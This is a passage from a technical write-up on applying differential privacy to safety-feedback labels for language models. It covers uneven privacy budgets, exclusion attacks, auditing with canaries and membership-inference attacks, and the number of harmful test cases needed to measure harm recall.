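When the privacy budget is set per person, the developer can sometimes do this without increasing anyone's total. Suppose each of 1,000 annotators has a total budget of 5 and labels one severe-harm pair and 49 ordinary ones. An even split gives each label 0.1, while assigning 1.76 to the severe-harm label leaves 0.066 for each of the others. Compared with the even split, the uneven one raises the value of the severe-harm labels from 2.5 clean pairs to 500 and lowers that of the 49,000 ordinary labels from 122 to 53. This is a good exchange because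 the ordinary labels were of little use even with the even split. It wouldn't work if a few specialists labelled all the severe-harm pairs, because they would have no ordinary labels to take budget from.

The main objection to a higher ε is that it would weaken the privacy guarantee for the people most likely to need it. Feedback about severe harm may be the most sensitive in the dataset. Someone who reports dangerous advice about a Parkinson's drug, for example, probably has the disease or cares for someone who does. Rare records also tend to leak more in practice. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) found that membership inference worked best on the smallest subgroups across all the datasets and models it tested.

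The choice of ε can also reveal the category. This reveals nothing new if annotators rate public prompts and the category depends only on the prompt. But if the category depends on a user's private conversation, the ε attached to a label shows that the user encountered a severe harm. With randomised response, the training team must learn this, because it needs a label's flip rate to correct for flips.

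Research on unequal privacy guarantees has found the same problem. *One-sided Differential Privacy* (2017) uses a policy that marks each record as sensitive or non-sensitive and protects only the sensitive ones. If a system withholds only those records, anyone can infer that a missing record is sensitive. *Privacy Leakage over Dependent Attributes in One-Sided Differential Privacy* (2021) describes this inference, known as an exclusion attack, and a form of randomised response that limits it by also withholding some non-sensitive records at random. At ε = 1, this method withholds 37% of the non-sensitive records, so a record's absence can raise the odds that it is sensitive by a factor of at most 2.72.

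Chaudhuri and Courtade (2025) show in *Managing Correlations in Data and Privacy Demand* that the standard definition for unequal privacy budgets doesn't hide the budgets themselves, because it compares datasets in which one person's data change but their ε stays the same. This is a problem if ε is related to the data. In a survey of body weight, for instance, very heavy or very light people might ask for more privacy. Chaudhuri and Courtade instead compare a dataset with the same dataset plus one person's data and ε.

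One method that satisfies their definition first samples the records, keeping those with a smaller ε less often, and then applies the same guarantee to every record it kept. In the worked example, a trusted party could keep every severe-harm record and about 36% of the ordinary ones, then train at ε = 1.76. No label would carry a visible category, but the developer would lose almost two thirds of the ordinary records.

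A stricter requirement is that the privacy guarantee must hold even when changing a record also changes its ε. *Limits of Personalizing Differential Privacy Budgets* (Cyffers and Ziani, 2026) proves that, under this requirement, every record's effective ε is at most twice the smallest ε in the dataset. If ordinary labels have ε = 1, the ε for severe-harm labels can't usefully exceed 2. The example's 1.76 is below that limit, but ordinary randomised response at the two rates still wouldn't hide the category well enough to meet the requirement.

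Cyffers and Ziani also question how much unequal budgets help. Their simple alternative is to choose one ε, discard the data of anyone who asked for a smaller one, and give everyone else the same guarantee. For estimating an average with two levels of ε, this rule's mean squared error is at most four times that of the best weighted average, and the gap is usually much smaller. With many levels, the gap can be larger.

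Their result doesn't directly apply to severe harm. In their problem, every record helps estimate the same average, whereas thousands of labels about ordinary answers may provide no information about a rare harm. The simple rule could also be dangerous here, because if people who report severe harms ask for the strongest privacy, a developer who discards the records with the strictest privacy budgets will discard their reports.

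A safer way to improve harm recall is to collect some severe-harm labels that need no privacy protection. In the worked example, the private labels at ε = 1 are equivalent to at most 214 clean pairs, so reaching the minimum would take at least 286 more. Paid testers could write the prompts and agree to have their labels used without noise. This doesn't weaken anyone else's privacy guarantee, though invented prompts may miss harms that real users encounter. If testers can't supply enough labels, a higher ε for severe categories is reasonable only if the prompts are public and the annotators have agreed to the higher ε.

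### Auditing the finished model

After training, the developer should attack the model to check for leaks. This audit can expose mistakes, such as an extra training stage that used the true labels, but it can't prove that the privacy guarantee holds, since a better attack might still succeed.

*Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (August 2026) measured privacy, helpfulness and harmlessness in the same models. The researchers combined 500 helpfulness and 500 harmlessness comparisons from Anthropic-HH with artificial comparisons in which the preferred answer withheld an invented private identifier and the rejected answer revealed it. These identifiers served as canaries, which are planted records that auditors use to look for leaks. The researchers trained each model with DPO for 100 steps.

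The table shows average results for Gemma 2 2B over three random seeds. The canary score is the average log-probability per token of the rest of an identifier, given its beginning, so a lower score means the model is less likely to complete the identifier. The last two columns give the AUROC of a membership attack, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

| Privacy pairs added | Helpfulness accuracy | Harmlessness accuracy | Canary score | Attack on all pairs | Attack on harmlessness pairs |
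|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.1% | 44.4% | −7.3 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 269 | 61.6% | 43.1% | −11.8 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| 538 | 60.9% | 43.1% | −12.6 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| 1,076 | 59.8% | 48.9% | −31.9 | 0.60 | 0.81 |

The attack works as well on the real harmlessness comparisons with 1,076 privacy pairs as with none. Overall measured leakage falls greatly when privacy pairs are added, but this is partly because the test then includes artificial pairs, on which the attack does no better than guessing. Adding privacy pairs appears to barely affect helpfulness.

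The canary scores are also poor evidence of reduced memorisation. The model trained without privacy pairs had never seen the identifiers, so it couldn't have memorised them. In the other models, DPO directly lowered the probability of answers containing the identifiers. An unusually low probability might help an attacker work out which identifiers were in the training data.

The safety results are weak as well. Harmlessness accuracy was below 50% in every condition, so the models favoured the answer people had rejected more often than the one they had chosen. These tests therefore can't measure how much of a learned safety preference a privacy method would preserve. In the smaller Gemma 3 270M model, harmlessness accuracy fell from 46.1% to 42.7% as the researchers added privacy pairs, a difference of only about five pairs in a test set of 150. The larger model showed no steady decline. The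 attack tests were smaller still, with as few as 17 training pairs from one source. The method also adds no differential privacy, so its results have no ε and can't help a developer choose one.

Its combination of measures is still worth copying, with canaries suited to the guarantee. For label privacy, the developer can add canary comparisons labeled by coin toss, apply the same random flipping to their labels as to the real ones, and measure how often an attacker guesses the original toss. At ε = 1, no attacker can be right more than 73.1% of the time on average. An 80% success rate would be strong evidence of a bug with 1,000 canaries, but could be chance with 100.

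The canaries should include rare kinds of harm. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) audited a model trained on coloured digits, using one canary from a minority group and one from a majority group. The lower bound on ε, estimated from how well an attack worked, was 1.145 for the minority canary and 0.043 for the majority one. An auditor who used only common examples would have found almost no leakage. The paper also tests a defence that filters out training records. The filter removed minority records more often and made the model less accurate for those groups, so a similar filter on safety feedback might remove rare reports of harm.

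The canaries' random labels can damage the model if they outnumber the real labels for a rare harm, so the developer should add the canaries only to the training data for a separate copy of the model that users never see. If the labels are randomly flipped once before any training, training this copy causes no further privacy loss. With DP-SGD, training it would use more of the privacy budget, so the developer could audit the training code on public data instead.

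### How many harmful test cases are enough

An estimate of harm recall is useful only if the test has enough harmful cases. The table gives the approximate number of harmful cases needed for a 95% confidence interval of a given width.

| True recall | ±10 points | ±5 points | ±3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35 | 140 | 385 |
| 50% | 95 | 385 | 1,070 |

These numbers apply to each category separately. With 19 categories, a margin of five points at 90% recall requires about 2,700 harmful cases in total. A developer who can't collect that many should concentrate on the categories where a missed case would do the most damage.

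The closer the true recall is to the minimum, the more test cases it takes to confirm that recall is above it. If the true recall is 93% and the minimum is 90%, a test with 280 cases has only about an even chance of producing an interval entirely above the minimum. To compare two privacy budgets, the developer needs about 680 cases per model for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in recall from 90% to 85%, or fewer if both models are tested on the same cases.

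The cases also have to differ in substance, since twenty rewordings of one request provide little more information than the original. The test needs safe answers as well, to measure false positives. With 1,000 safe answers, a measured false positive rate of 1% has a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points.

These intervals account only for uncertainty from the choice of test cases. Training with a different draw of privacy noise could produce a model with different recall, so the developer should repeat the public-data runs with new noise and check how often recall falls below the minimum.
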